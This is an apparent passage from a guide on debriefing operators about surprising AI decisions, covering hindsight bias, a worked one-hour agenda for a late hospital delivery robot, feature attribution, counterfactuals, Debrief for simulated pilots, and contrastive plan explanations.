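| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
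|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a known fault | 18% | 12% |

People using the procedure reported more problems than people working without it, and a slightly larger share of their reports were right. They did better on each of the ten faults and found about three times the share of faults overall. The paper describes them as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities.

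Even with the procedure, the average participant found only about two of the ten faults, and more than four-fifths of the reports identified none of them. Some of those reports may have been fair criticisms of the AI's play, since participants could report anything they considered a problem, but engineers would still have to sort through them. The two-hour sessions were probably too short for the task, which may explain some of the missed faults.

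People using the procedure also spent significantly longer at both points in the game, although they did not report a significantly higher workload. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra time, which the experiment can't separate from the effects of the extra questions, the labels or the row-by-row search. Participants whose labels named an idea from the game or from AI, such as "bad prediction", tended to score higher, but this may be because better analysts write better labels.

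Participants also knew there were problems to find, whereas an operator in a real debriefing usually doesn't know whether a surprising decision was a fault. If the system mostly works, a procedure that doubles the number of complaints could be a nuisance. The procedure seems best suited to finding possible problems for engineers to check. The experiment doesn't support letting operators decide on their own that a system is broken.

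### A replay that operators can question

The Lincoln Laboratory tool that led to ARCADE supports a freer kind of session. Gu and colleagues built it from four parts:

- **A synchronised replay** shows the human player's view and the AI agent's view side by side.
- **A timeline** of logged events supplies markers for the replay, so that the user can jump to the moments when the agent's behaviour changed.
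- **A mission document**, which someone writes beforehand, describes the task, what each team member can do and how the agent makes decisions.
- **A chat window** lets the user question a language model about what happened.

The software also sends the model the current time in the video with each question, so a user can pause the replay and ask what the agent is doing "now".

The mission document needs as much checking as the log, because it describes to the language model how the agent is supposed to work. If engineers change the agent and forget to update the document, the model may explain the agent's decisions using a rule that no longer applies.

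Gu and colleagues proposed a user study but reported no results, so there is no evidence that the tool helps people understand the agent better. In the study, people would build three houses with the agent, and some would use the tool after each round. The researchers would introduce random errors into what the agent perceived, decided or did, and see whether people could work out what had gone wrong. This is a good design because the researchers would know the true cause.

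The tool also lets users ask for an explanation before they have thought about the problem themselves. The facilitator could easily combine it with the Oregon State procedure by showing the replay immediately but keeping the chat closed until everyone has written down what they expected and why.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. One morning it takes a service tunnel instead of the main corridor, waits a long time for a lift and arrives 14 minutes late, so the laboratory has to throw a sample away. The ward supervisor thinks the robot made an obvious mistake, while the engineer thinks it worked as designed.

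Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The supervisor now feels that anyone could have foreseen the wait for the lift, even if nobody did that morning. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. If the lift had come at once, the supervisor might have admired the same choice of route, or never noticed it.

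Hindsight bias can hide a gap in the operator's mental model, since an operator who believes they knew it all along sees nothing to learn. Outcome bias draws attention to decisions that ended badly, so poor decisions that ended well by luck go unexamined. Teams should therefore sometimes debrief a success, particularly one that nobody can explain. When a decision ended badly, the facilitator can ask whether the group would still object to it if the lift had come at once.

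It is safer to have operators write down their expectations before they see any explanation than to ask them to recall those expectations later. *AAR Process* (2021), a paper on after-action reviews for teams in dangerous work, warns that events rarely happened exactly as people remember them. Once the supervisor has read that the robot's map showed the corridor as closed, they can easily believe they suspected this from the start. A note written beforehand, such as "I expected the corridor, and I think the route software is broken," shows how far their view has moved.

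In the Oregon State studies, people wrote their predictions before they saw the AI's move. An operator in a real debriefing usually knows the outcome already, so a note they write in the session can protect them from the influence of the explanation but not from hindsight.

There are two practical ways around this. At the briefing before the shift, operators can write down what they expect the robot to do, but they will not foresee every decision that later matters. Or the facilitator can find a colleague who hasn't heard about the incident, play the recording up to the decision and ask what the robot will do next. The colleague may lack some of the supervisor's local knowledge, but can't be influenced by an outcome they don't know.

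Writing expectations first is sensible, but its benefit is unproven. Mai and colleagues thought that predicting the AI's moves led participants to form their own explanations, which can help people learn. But in the controlled experiment by Khanna and colleagues, both groups made predictions, so the results can't show whether predicting made any difference. Writing expectations down takes only a few minutes and leaves a useful record, so it still seems worth doing.

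### A one-hour agenda for a disputed decision

The agenda below is for the late delivery. The participants are the supervisor, a colleague who has not heard about the incident, an engineer and a facilitator who neither manages the supervisor nor works for the robot's maker. Beforehand, the engineer saves a copy of the record and prepares a replay that stops just before the robot chooses its route. The facilitator asks everyone not to discuss the case until the session starts.

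Roughly a quarter of the hour goes to preparation, half to the decision itself and a quarter to lessons. Mai and colleagues took these proportions from guidance on medical debriefings.

| Minutes | Question | Written output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Which decision do we want to explain, and who will see our notes? | One neutral sentence that identifies the decision and its time |
| 5–15 | What was the robot meant to do, and within what limits? | The delivery target, the rules in force and how the robot plans its route |
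| 15–22 | With the replay stopped, what will the robot do next, and what should it do? | Two separate answers from each person, written in silence |
| 22–28 | What did it do? | A timeline that everyone accepts, with no causes in it yet |
| 28–33 | Why do you think it did that? | Each person's own guess, and how sure they are |
| 33–45 | What reason do the record and the explanation support? | The proposed reason, with the log entries for and against it |
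| 45–52 | What result would show that this reason is wrong? | One test, with a name and a deadline |
| 52–60 | Would we let the robot make this kind of choice again, and what should change? | A decision on its use, and one change with a name and a deadline |

For the first 15 minutes, nobody mentions the delay or which route the robot took, so that the colleague can make a fair prediction. The group might introduce the topic as "the robot's choice of route at 9:02". The supervisor and the engineer already know what happened, so they write down what they would have expected that morning and mark their notes as written with that knowledge. If the supervisor wrote anything relevant before the shift, the group puts it beside the new note.

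In this invented case, the colleague predicts that the robot will take the main corridor because it is shorter. The supervisor would have expected the same, and guesses that the route software is broken. The engineer guesses that the robot was avoiding a crowd. At minute 33 the facilitator opens the record, which shows that all three were wrong. The robot's map had the corridor marked as closed because a cleaner had reported a wet floor the night before and nobody had removed the closure.

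The closure is a good explanation, but the group hasn't yet shown that it caused the decision. The engineer agrees to rerun the decision that afternoon with the corridor marked as open and everything else unchanged. If the robot still takes the tunnel, the closure didn't change its choice. Until the rerun, the group records the closure as the probable reason.

The group decides that the robot can keep choosing its own routes as long as the supervisor checks the list of closures at the start of each shift. The engineer will also ask the manufacturer to display closed corridors on the ward's screen. The supervisor's check is useful whatever the rerun shows, because an out-of-date closure could lead to a bad route on another day.

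A small, routine surprise doesn't need a full hour. The operator could spend five minutes writing down what they expected, reading the explanation and noting what they would now predict. The full session is for decisions that caused harm, keep recurring or cause serious disagreement. If participants still disagree at minute 52, the facilitator should record both explanations and a test that could separate them, because agreeing just to finish on time might leave everyone with the wrong idea of the robot.

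## Answering questions about a single classification or score

The hospital robot was late because its map showed the corridor as closed, and that was in the record. Many classifiers and scoring systems leave nothing so easy to read. A program that scores a loan application at 0.38 may combine hundreds of inputs through millions of learned weights, so explaining the score requires a further method. Each method suits only some questions, so the group should settle on its question first.

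### Sorting the questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM for *Questioning the AI* and compiled a bank of user questions in nine categories. Five broader groups are enough for a debriefing.

| The operator's question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| What did it see? | The recorded inputs, and a description of the data it learned from |
| Why this? | Feature attribution, a rule that the case fits, or similar past cases |
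| Why not that? | A counterfactual explanation, or a similar case with the other outcome |
| What if? | The system's output when someone changes an input |
| When does it fail? | Error rates on cases like this one, and a list of known limits |

A sensible first step is to check the input the system received. If a failed lookup set an applicant's income to zero in the bank's program, the group has probably found the problem and may not need the other methods.

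The designers reported that users cared most about particular decisions, usually surprising ones. Accuracy figures ranked near the bottom of users' concerns, partly because users didn't know what to do with them. The available tools also answered "why" questions better than "why not" questions. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, had tried LIME, a method that approximates a system's behaviour around one case with a simple weighted sum. LIME could attribute a prediction of poor sales to a product's boot cut, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

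These are designers' impressions of their users, all from one company. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) reports 54 questions from users themselves, nine doctors and research nurses, about a planned system for predicting emergencies such as unplanned hospital stays. It recommends asking people why they want to know and what a good answer would look like. A facilitator can do the same, since the answer often depends on what the operator could do next. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) lists 60 different actions that nine doctors and five teachers said in interviews they would take with such information, including calling a pharmacist and speaking to a caregiver.

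### Three levels of transparency

People can only ask about things that occur to them. A checklist helps with the rest, and operators of military robots have one in the situation-awareness transparency model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what an operator needs to know into three levels:

- **Level 1** covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
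- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

The levels are separate, and an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. But information at one level can also help people understand another. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports an experiment in which people understood a simulated robot's reasons better when the display included its predictions.

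Chen and colleagues had live displays in mind, but in a debriefing the group can also use Level 3 to compare the system's forecast with what happened, if the system saved it. A classifier usually makes no such forecast, so researchers have adapted the level. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Sanneman and Shah, 2024) links it to counterfactual questions, such as what a self-driving car would do if the scene changed. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) turns the three levels into "what?", "why?" and "what if?" for a planned system that would classify damage to aircraft engine parts.

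### Why this rather than that?

The inspectors whom Cabour and colleagues studied have to tell a nick from a dent because the limits on acceptable damage differ. The two look alike, but a nick usually has raised material along its edge and a dent usually doesn't. If the system labels a mark a nick and an inspector asks why, the answer needs to mention the raised edge. A list of everything that counted towards the label might include the mark's depth, width and position, which would fit a dent just as well.

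*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Tim Miller, 2017) surveys over 250 works from philosophy and psychology. (Tim Miller is not the Christopher Miller who argued for moving explanation out of the task.) The survey's main point is that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else they expected. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. A contrastive question asks why the fact occurred rather than the foil.

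A good answer to such a question meets what the philosopher Peter Lipton called the Difference Condition. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) describes this condition as requiring the explainer to give a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil not happening. This makes the explainer's job easier, because they can leave out causes that the two histories share. The foil also shows which part of the system the questioner has misunderstood.

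A foil can be another outcome for the same case, or it can come from another case or another time. An operator at the bank might ask why the program refused an applicant rather than approving them, why it refused this applicant but approved their neighbour, or why it refused someone in June whom it had approved in March. The group needs the neighbour's record to answer the second question and the software version from March to answer the third.

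Philosophers disagree about whether every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller reviews, think that people sometimes just want to know how something happened. That seems right, but the disagreement matters little in a debriefing, where surprise prompts most questions. The practical difficulty is that people often don't state the foil. In the one-hour agenda, the participants have already written down what they expected, so the facilitator can find the foil in their notes.

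Miller also suggests that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a less likely explanation may sometimes be better than a likelier one because it is more convincing. A debriefing should still give the likelier explanation. The pilot who heard that an unknown aircraft had caused the early return learned the wrong lesson from a convincing explanation.

### Feature attribution and Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known approach adapts economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a team's winnings among players who contribute more together than apart.

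In a hypothetical example, a monitor on a water pump scores the risk of failure and sounds an alarm at 0.6 or above. The score is 0.2 with neither strong vibration nor high temperature, 0.5 with strong vibration alone, 0.3 with high temperature alone and 0.9 with both. Last night both were present and the alarm sounded.

An operator can divide the credit between signals A and B by starting with neither and adding them one at a time, in each order. If A comes first, it raises the score by 0.3, and B then raises it by 0.4. If B comes first, it raises the score by 0.1, and A then raises it by 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives A 0.45 and B 0.25. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the score with neither signal (0.2) and the score with both (0.9).

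With more inputs there are more orders to average over. The general formula for the credit of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* are present. The bracket is the change in score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

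Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular tool SHAP on this formula. They showed that, among methods that add up a credit for each input, only Shapley values have three attractive properties. The credits plus a starting value equal the output exactly. An absent input gets no credit. If the system changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its credit doesn't fall.

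Without the vibration, the pump's score would have been 0.6 lower, not 0.45 lower as the credit might suggest, because the score with B alone is 0.3. The credits also don't show how the signals work together. Of the 0.7 rise, 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the standard Shapley rule splits such a joint effect equally, as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) explains. So A gets 0.3 of its own plus 0.15, and B gets 0.1 plus 0.15.

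Now suppose a second monitor adds 0.45 for vibration and 0.25 for heat. It would score 0.65 with vibration alone, 0.45 with heat alone and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values for last night are identical to the first monitor's, but unlike the first, it would sound the alarm for vibration alone. An operator who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which monitor was on the pump, and so could not predict whether the alarm would sound the next time the pump shook without overheating.

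The credits also describe the monitor, not the pump. If vibration is harmless in this model of pump, the monitor is wrong to react to it, but A will still get a credit of 0.45.

The pump example is simple because a signal can be absent. Every applicant has an age, so SHAP has to estimate what the score would be without that information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes two ways of doing this, both with drawbacks. One fills in ages while ignoring the applicant's other details. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the program's scores for them may be meaningless. The paper cites work by Slack and others, who built discriminatory models that behaved differently on these artificial cases and so looked fair in the explanations.

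The other way fills in only ages that fit the remaining details. It can then attribute influence to an input the program never uses, because that input helps predict one it does use. This may help investigators looking for hidden discrimination, but it will mislead an engineer looking for a fault.

A more basic objection is that exact Shapley values can give credit to an input that is irrelevant to the prediction and none to one that is relevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents such cases, which prove that the problem can occur but not that it is common in practice. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys a corrected version of the scores. Until such corrections are in general use, it is safest to treat a high credit as a reason to investigate an input.

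### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). As their title suggests, the person who receives the explanation doesn't need to understand the system's internal workings. The usual method is to search for the smallest change that is enough:

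$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here *x* is the recorded case, *x′* is a changed version of it, *d* measures the size of the change, *f* is the system's decision, and *y′* is the operator's foil, the decision they had expected.

For the pump, *y′* is "no alarm", which requires a score below 0.6, and *d* can be the number of signals changed. Without vibration the score falls to 0.3, and without heat it falls to 0.5. Either change alone prevents the alarm, so there are two equally small counterfactual explanations. An operator told only that a cooler pump would not have set off the alarm might conclude that heat was the problem and vibration didn't matter.

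If the alarm sounded at 0.4 instead, removing the heat would no longer silence it, but removing the vibration would. At 0.25, both signals would have to be removed. The Shapley values are the same for all three thresholds because they describe the score, not the decision based on it. An operator who wants to know why the alarm sounded, and not just why the score was high, also needs the threshold.

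With many inputs, the number of valid answers can become very large. A bank's program might have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more, missed one fewer payment, or asked for £2,000 less. Which change counts as smallest depends on how somebody chose to compare pounds with missed payments. A common convention is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, but other conventions would produce other answers. An organisation could also pick whichever answer it finds least embarrassing. The facilitator should therefore ask for several answers and how the software selected them.

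A search may find that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant were five years younger, or had worked ten more years without growing older. Designers often rule out such impossible changes, but whether they should depends on the purpose. These answers don't help an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Investigators, however, need to know that a younger applicant would have got the loan, and a search that holds age fixed would miss this. Even an impossible combination of values can help engineers, because faulty sensors and failed lookups produce such combinations, but operators learn little from it about how the system treats real people.

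A change that improves a score may not improve the situation the score describes. One clinician in the study by Liao and colleagues wanted to know whether adjusting a patient's care would lower the patient's risk. A counterfactual explanation can only identify what would lower the predicted risk. If the system has learned that patients with many recent tests tend to be ill, cancelling a test might lower the score but harm the patient. Doctors need medical evidence to decide what would help.

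### Similar cases and extracted rules

Some people find an example easier to use than a list of inputs. One designer in the IBM interviews said that natural resource analysts already relied on analogy, so similar examples suited them. The software can show a past case that got the same result, or one that differs only slightly from the current case but got a different result. The second kind helps answer "why not that?" because it gives the operator a real example of the alternative to compare.

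A search tool may find similar cases using features that had little effect on the score. For example, it may match two patients by age and diagnosis when the scoring system relied mostly on their medication. Unless the scoring system itself decides by comparing cases, a similar case shows only what the system did there, and the operator still has to guess why.

Rule extraction fits readable rules to a system's decisions. A tool might summarise the pump monitor as "sound the alarm if vibration and temperature are both high". *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) points out that rules have an advantage over weights because they show the threshold at which a decision changes. But extracted rules only approximate the system. If they match it on 95 cases out of 100, the disputed decision may be one of the other five. Before anyone discusses the rules, the engineer should check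 that they at least reproduce that decision.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction, including about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists the researchers surveyed often used improvised rules of thumb to choose between them.

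Such a disagreement doesn't always mean that one method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows this with a model that multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1. If both inputs are 0 at the starting point used for comparison, each gets half the credit. If the first is already 1 there, the second gets all of it.

The pump's attributions also depend on the starting point. The values of 0.45 and 0.25 compare last night with a night when neither signal was present. But suppose this pump always vibrates, and an engineer compares last night with an ordinary night, when the score was 0.5. Heat then gets the whole 0.4 rise and vibration gets nothing. Both results are correct, because each starting point is a different foil. Most tables of data have no neutral starting point, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that using zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change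 an attribution.

Credits can also change when somebody adds a redundant input. Suppose the pump has a second thermometer, C, which always agrees with B. With the method that accounts for such links between inputs, Kumar and colleagues' calculation gives vibration a credit of 0.5 and each thermometer 0.1. Vibration now has five times the credit of either thermometer, whereas it had less than twice the credit of heat when there was only one, even though the monitor gives the same scores.

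When two methods disagree, the facilitator should first check whether both were applied to the same question. The engineer can write the starting point, the list of inputs and the treatment of missing values beside each result. If these differ, the group should keep the result whose starting point matches the operator's foil. If the operator asks why the alarm sounded last night and not on other nights when the pump vibrated, the matching result uses those other nights as its starting point and attributes the alarm entirely to heat.

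If the settings match and the results still differ, the facilitator should note what the methods agree on, record the rest as unresolved, and ask for a counterfactual experiment on the disputed inputs. For the pump, that means rerunning last night's case without the vibration and then without the heat. The group shouldn't average the results, because the average may describe neither of them, or take a vote, because several methods can share the same flaw. The engineer and the operator also shouldn't each keep the result that clears them of blame.

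### The case for models that people can read

Some models are simple enough to explain without these methods. If a bank used a scorecard that added points for income and subtracted them for missed payments, an operator could check a refusal by hand. Lundberg and Lee accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They developed SHAP for complex models, which are often the most accurate on large datasets.

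In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the need for complex models in many high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, an operator can't tell whether a given case is among the 10% it gets wrong.

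Rudin also argues that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can read those rules and object to them, for instance because they treat young men more harshly than young women.

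One objection is that simple models perform worse than complex ones on images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Cabour and colleagues similarly say that complex models have outperformed readable ones in medicine and education. Rudin answers that researchers can design even image classifiers to show their reasoning, for example by comparing parts of a picture with parts of known examples. This is possible, but such classifiers take more work to design and are harder to read than a scorecard.

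Another reply is that a model can be open to inspection but hard to follow. People can read a scorecard with eight lines but not a decision tree with 4,000 branches, even though every branch is on the page. User experiments are needed to test whether operators can predict what a readable model will do.

Rudin has the stronger argument for scores based on ordinary tables of data. An organisation that buys a complex system for this should ask the supplier to show how much accuracy a readable one would lose. If the loss is very small, the complex system makes every later debriefing harder for almost no benefit. By the time of a debriefing, though, somebody has usually chosen the system already, and the group has to work with it.

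## Answering questions about plans and sequences of actions

A bank's program is finished with an applicant once it produces a score, but a delivery robot keeps making choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Suppose the hospital robot stops at a charging dock for four minutes although its battery is at 60%. The reason may be a goal the ward supervisor doesn't know about, such as a second delivery to a distant wing. It may also be an earlier step, such as a detour that used more power than planned, or a prediction that there will be a queue at the dock later in the morning. Feature attribution for the moment the robot stopped might correctly identify the battery level and the short distance to the dock as factors without explaining to the supervisor why it was charging at 60%.

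Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, imagine a robot that plans and carries out an exploration and is then debriefed by its supervisor. To answer fully, it has to explain which alternatives it considered, what it did and why, where events departed from the plan, and how it adapted. No single method covers all of this. The choice of method depends mainly on whether people wrote the system's rules, gave it a planner, or let it learn by trial and error.

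### Debrief and the simulated fighter pilot

In the early 1990s, W. Lewis Johnson of the University of Southern California built a program called Debrief to question a simulated fighter pilot after its missions. The US military wanted simulated pilots for training and testing tactics, and had to know whether they behaved as human pilots would. Watching them wasn't enough to tell, because two pilots can make the same turn after assessing the situation differently.

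*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes a typical mission for a simulated pilot. The pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A friendly radar plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot closes in, shoots it down and returns to patrol. The user then gets a written summary, picks a line such as "I started using my weapons" and asks for the reason.

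Debrief explained a decision by identifying the facts that mattered to it. Printing the rules the pilot program used would have been less helpful, because a single mission triggered more than 6,000, and many concerned the program's workings and had little to do with air combat. Debrief saved the situation at each decision that the developers had marked as worth explaining. When a user asked about one, the software restored that situation in a part of the pilot program sealed off from the simulated aircraft and made the decision again. If the result was the same action, Debrief removed one fact from the situation and repeated the decision, then did the same with other facts. A fact mattered if removing it led to a different action.

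For the decision to use weapons, this took seven reruns with altered situations. Two established that the enemy aircraft was relevant, and five identified which facts about it were. The relevant facts included that it was known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and that the pilot had already chosen a path for the interception. The reruns also showed that the pilot might have flown closer first in slightly different circumstances.

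The user could then ask about one of the reasons, such as why the pilot program had concluded that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief went back to the moment when that conclusion first appeared and tested it in the same way. The answer was that the aircraft was hostile, electronic equipment had identified it, and the radar plane had confirmed this. By repeating such questions, a user could trace an action back through the steps that led to it.

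Debrief needed to check first that the unaltered situation still produced the original action, because it saved each situation only after the program had selected an action. By then, the action could already have changed something. When the original decision did not recur, the software looked for a mixture of the saved situation and the one before it that would reproduce the decision. Engineers designing a recorder today can avoid this problem by saving the inputs before the system acts on them.

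Johnson acknowledged that Debrief might miss the reason when the pilot acted because something was absent, such as a friendly aircraft in the line of fire, since there was no fact to remove. Developers could avoid this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown". Removing facts one at a time also fails when either of two confirmations would have been enough for the pilot to fire. Removing just one changes nothing, so both will look irrelevant.

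US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief during its development found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They also kept wanting to question statements Debrief made in its explanations, so Johnson added questions about the program's conclusions. Debrief's English was clumsy, with a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases, but the pilots didn't much mind. This feedback was informal, and Johnson reported no test of whether the explanations helped the pilots predict what the simulated pilot would do. Still, every reason Debrief found in this way had passed an experiment on the program that made the decision, which few later explanation tools can match.

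Reasons are easier to find in systems that store explicit goals and "beliefs", statements that the program treats as true. Sado and colleagues describe designs that log both with every action and later select a few as the explanation. For the stop at the charging dock, the goal might be the second delivery and the belief might be that the dock would be busy after ten. If the supervisor already knows about the delivery, the explanation should include the belief about the dock. A logged belief may still have had no effect on the action, so it is worth testing this by removing the belief and rerunning the decision, as Debrief did.

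### "Why not my plan?"

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Engineers give it a model of the task that specifies the starting situation, the available actions, what each action requires and changes, and a quantity to minimize, such as time. When operators see the plan, they often have a different one in mind, or at least a step they would have left out.

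In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions. The researchers classed about 90% as contrastive questions about the plan. That figure depends somewhat on what counts as contrastive, because the largest group, 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan at all, and the only alternative was leaving it out. Another 35 were about why the plan used one action rather than another at a given point, and 17 were about why it didn't use a particular action.

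One method has the planner try the operator's alternative. The software turns the operator's question into a constraint, such as "don't use this action" or "do this before that", and adds it to the planning model. The same planner then solves the changed problem. The operator sees the two plans side by side, with their differences marked and the cost of each, and can add another constraint or go back and try a different one.

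In the researchers' warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry put away two pallets in about 20 units of time. Jerry carries a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6, passing shelves 4 and 5. If a user asks why Jerry goes from shelf 4 to shelf 5, the software makes a new plan with that move forbidden. The shelves form a ring, and going round the other side takes Jerry 16 units of travel instead of 9. The planner might save some of that time by also changing Tom's work, but then the new plan would differ from the old one in ways the user never asked about.

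The comparison can come out in several ways, and each gives the group something different to check.

| Result of forcing the alternative | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| It costs more | The planner's choice was better by its own measure | Does that measure include what the operator cares about? |
| It costs the same | The choice between them was arbitrary | Should the operator's preference become a rule? |
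| It costs less | The planner missed a better plan | Did it stop searching too early? |
| The planner finds no plan | A rule or recorded fact forbids the alternative, or time ran out | Which rule or fact? Does a longer search help? |

If the engineer had forced the hospital robot to take the main corridor that morning, the planner would have found no plan, because its map showed the corridor as closed. The supervisor would have learned at once that the robot had no choice between the corridor and the tunnel.

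Krarup and colleagues timed how long the method takes to find a second plan, using randomly generated questions about standard test problems, such as scheduling a space station's crew. For each of the problems they compared, the second plan took a median of under four seconds longer to find than the original, though one took almost two minutes longer. The most common kind of question people asked requires the planner to leave out an action, and in two of the four crew problems it found no such plan within its time limit.

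Some operators will not be satisfied to learn that their own plan scores worse. Krarup and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that questions about mission plans often arise because people and planners have different preferences. If the planner measures only time, its explanations will not include the fact that the tunnel route, unlike the corridor route, keeps a noisy robot away from sleeping patients. The researchers accept that a user may still believe afterwards that their own plan was better. That would be useful to learn in a debriefing, because somebody could then add the missing preference to the model.

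The engineer also has to run the comparison from the recorded situation, using the estimates available to the planner at the time. If the model predicted a one-minute wait for the lift and the robot waited ten, using the ten-minute figure would make the planner's choice seem unreasonable. That figure is relevant to a separate question, which is why the forecast was so far off.

### Model reconciliation

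An operator may know that their own plan would fail, or be worse than the planner's, without understanding why. Usually the planner's model contains something the operator doesn't know, and model reconciliation tries to identify it.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot called Fetch that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block somewhere else, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the balance problem will think tucking the arm was a waste of time. The explanation corrects that person's picture of the task by adding one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm.

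More formally, an explanation is needed when

$$C(\pi, M_R) = C^{*}(M_R) \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M_H) > C^{*}(M_H)$$

Here *π* is the robot's plan, *M_R* is the robot's model of the task, and *M_H* is the person's. *C(π, M)* is the cost of the plan according to a model, and *C\*(M)* is the lowest cost of any plan that the model allows. So the robot's plan is the best one according to its own model but not according to the person's. The software searches for the smallest set of corrections to *M_H*, all taken from *M_R*, that makes *π* the lowest-cost plan in the corrected model too.

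Listing every difference between the two models would also work, but the list could be very long. A list of only the differences that involve actions in the plan would be shorter, but it may leave out the one that matters. For example, if a supervisor wonders why a robot didn't use the lift, the explanation may be a rule about lifts, even though the plan doesn't involve one.

The shortest explanation can later prove insufficient. The person in the Fetch example doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Telling them the arm rule is enough to make the plan look sensible. But if they later read that the torso must be down, the plan will seem to lack a step, unless they also know that tucking the arm lowers it. A slightly longer explanation that covers both the arm rule and this side effect will still hold whatever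 else they learn about the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues call this property monotonicity. It matters for operators who will keep working with the same robot, because they will usually learn more about it after the debriefing.

The method requires a complete description of what the person believes, in the same format as the robot's model, which nobody has for a ward supervisor. The notes that participants write before seeing the explanation are a rough substitute, and a facilitator can ask which conditions they thought the plan had to meet. The method also assumes that people can work out the best plan from their own model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that people aren't perfectly rational, but reports that studies have still found the explanations useful in many scenarios. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that people in studies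 using maps understood these explanations and thought them necessary. Those reactions are encouraging, but they don't show that people can predict the next plan correctly.

A more serious problem for a debriefing is that the software changes the person's model to match the robot's, even when the robot's model is wrong. In the case of the late blood sample, the supervisor thought the corridor was open, but the robot's map showed it as closed. Model reconciliation would correctly identify this difference and then explain that the corridor was closed. That explains the robot's decision, but it is false, because the floor had been dry for hours. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to respond by proposing a change to the robot's model. A safer explanation is "the robot's map showed the corridor as closed", which leaves the group to find out whether it really was closed.

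Sometimes the plan changes partway through. Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, a system that compares what happens with what its plan predicted. When the two differ, it infers a hidden cause and may set itself a new goal. A log of these mismatches would show the group when and why the system abandoned its original plan. The inferred cause is only the system's best guess, so the group should check it against other evidence.

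### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Many controllers have no written plan to compare. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives rewards and learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. If each estimate is a single number, an operator can see, for example, that holding scored 7 and going scored 6, but not why.

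Reward decomposition splits the estimate into parts. The engineers define separate kinds of reward, and the controller learns to predict each one:

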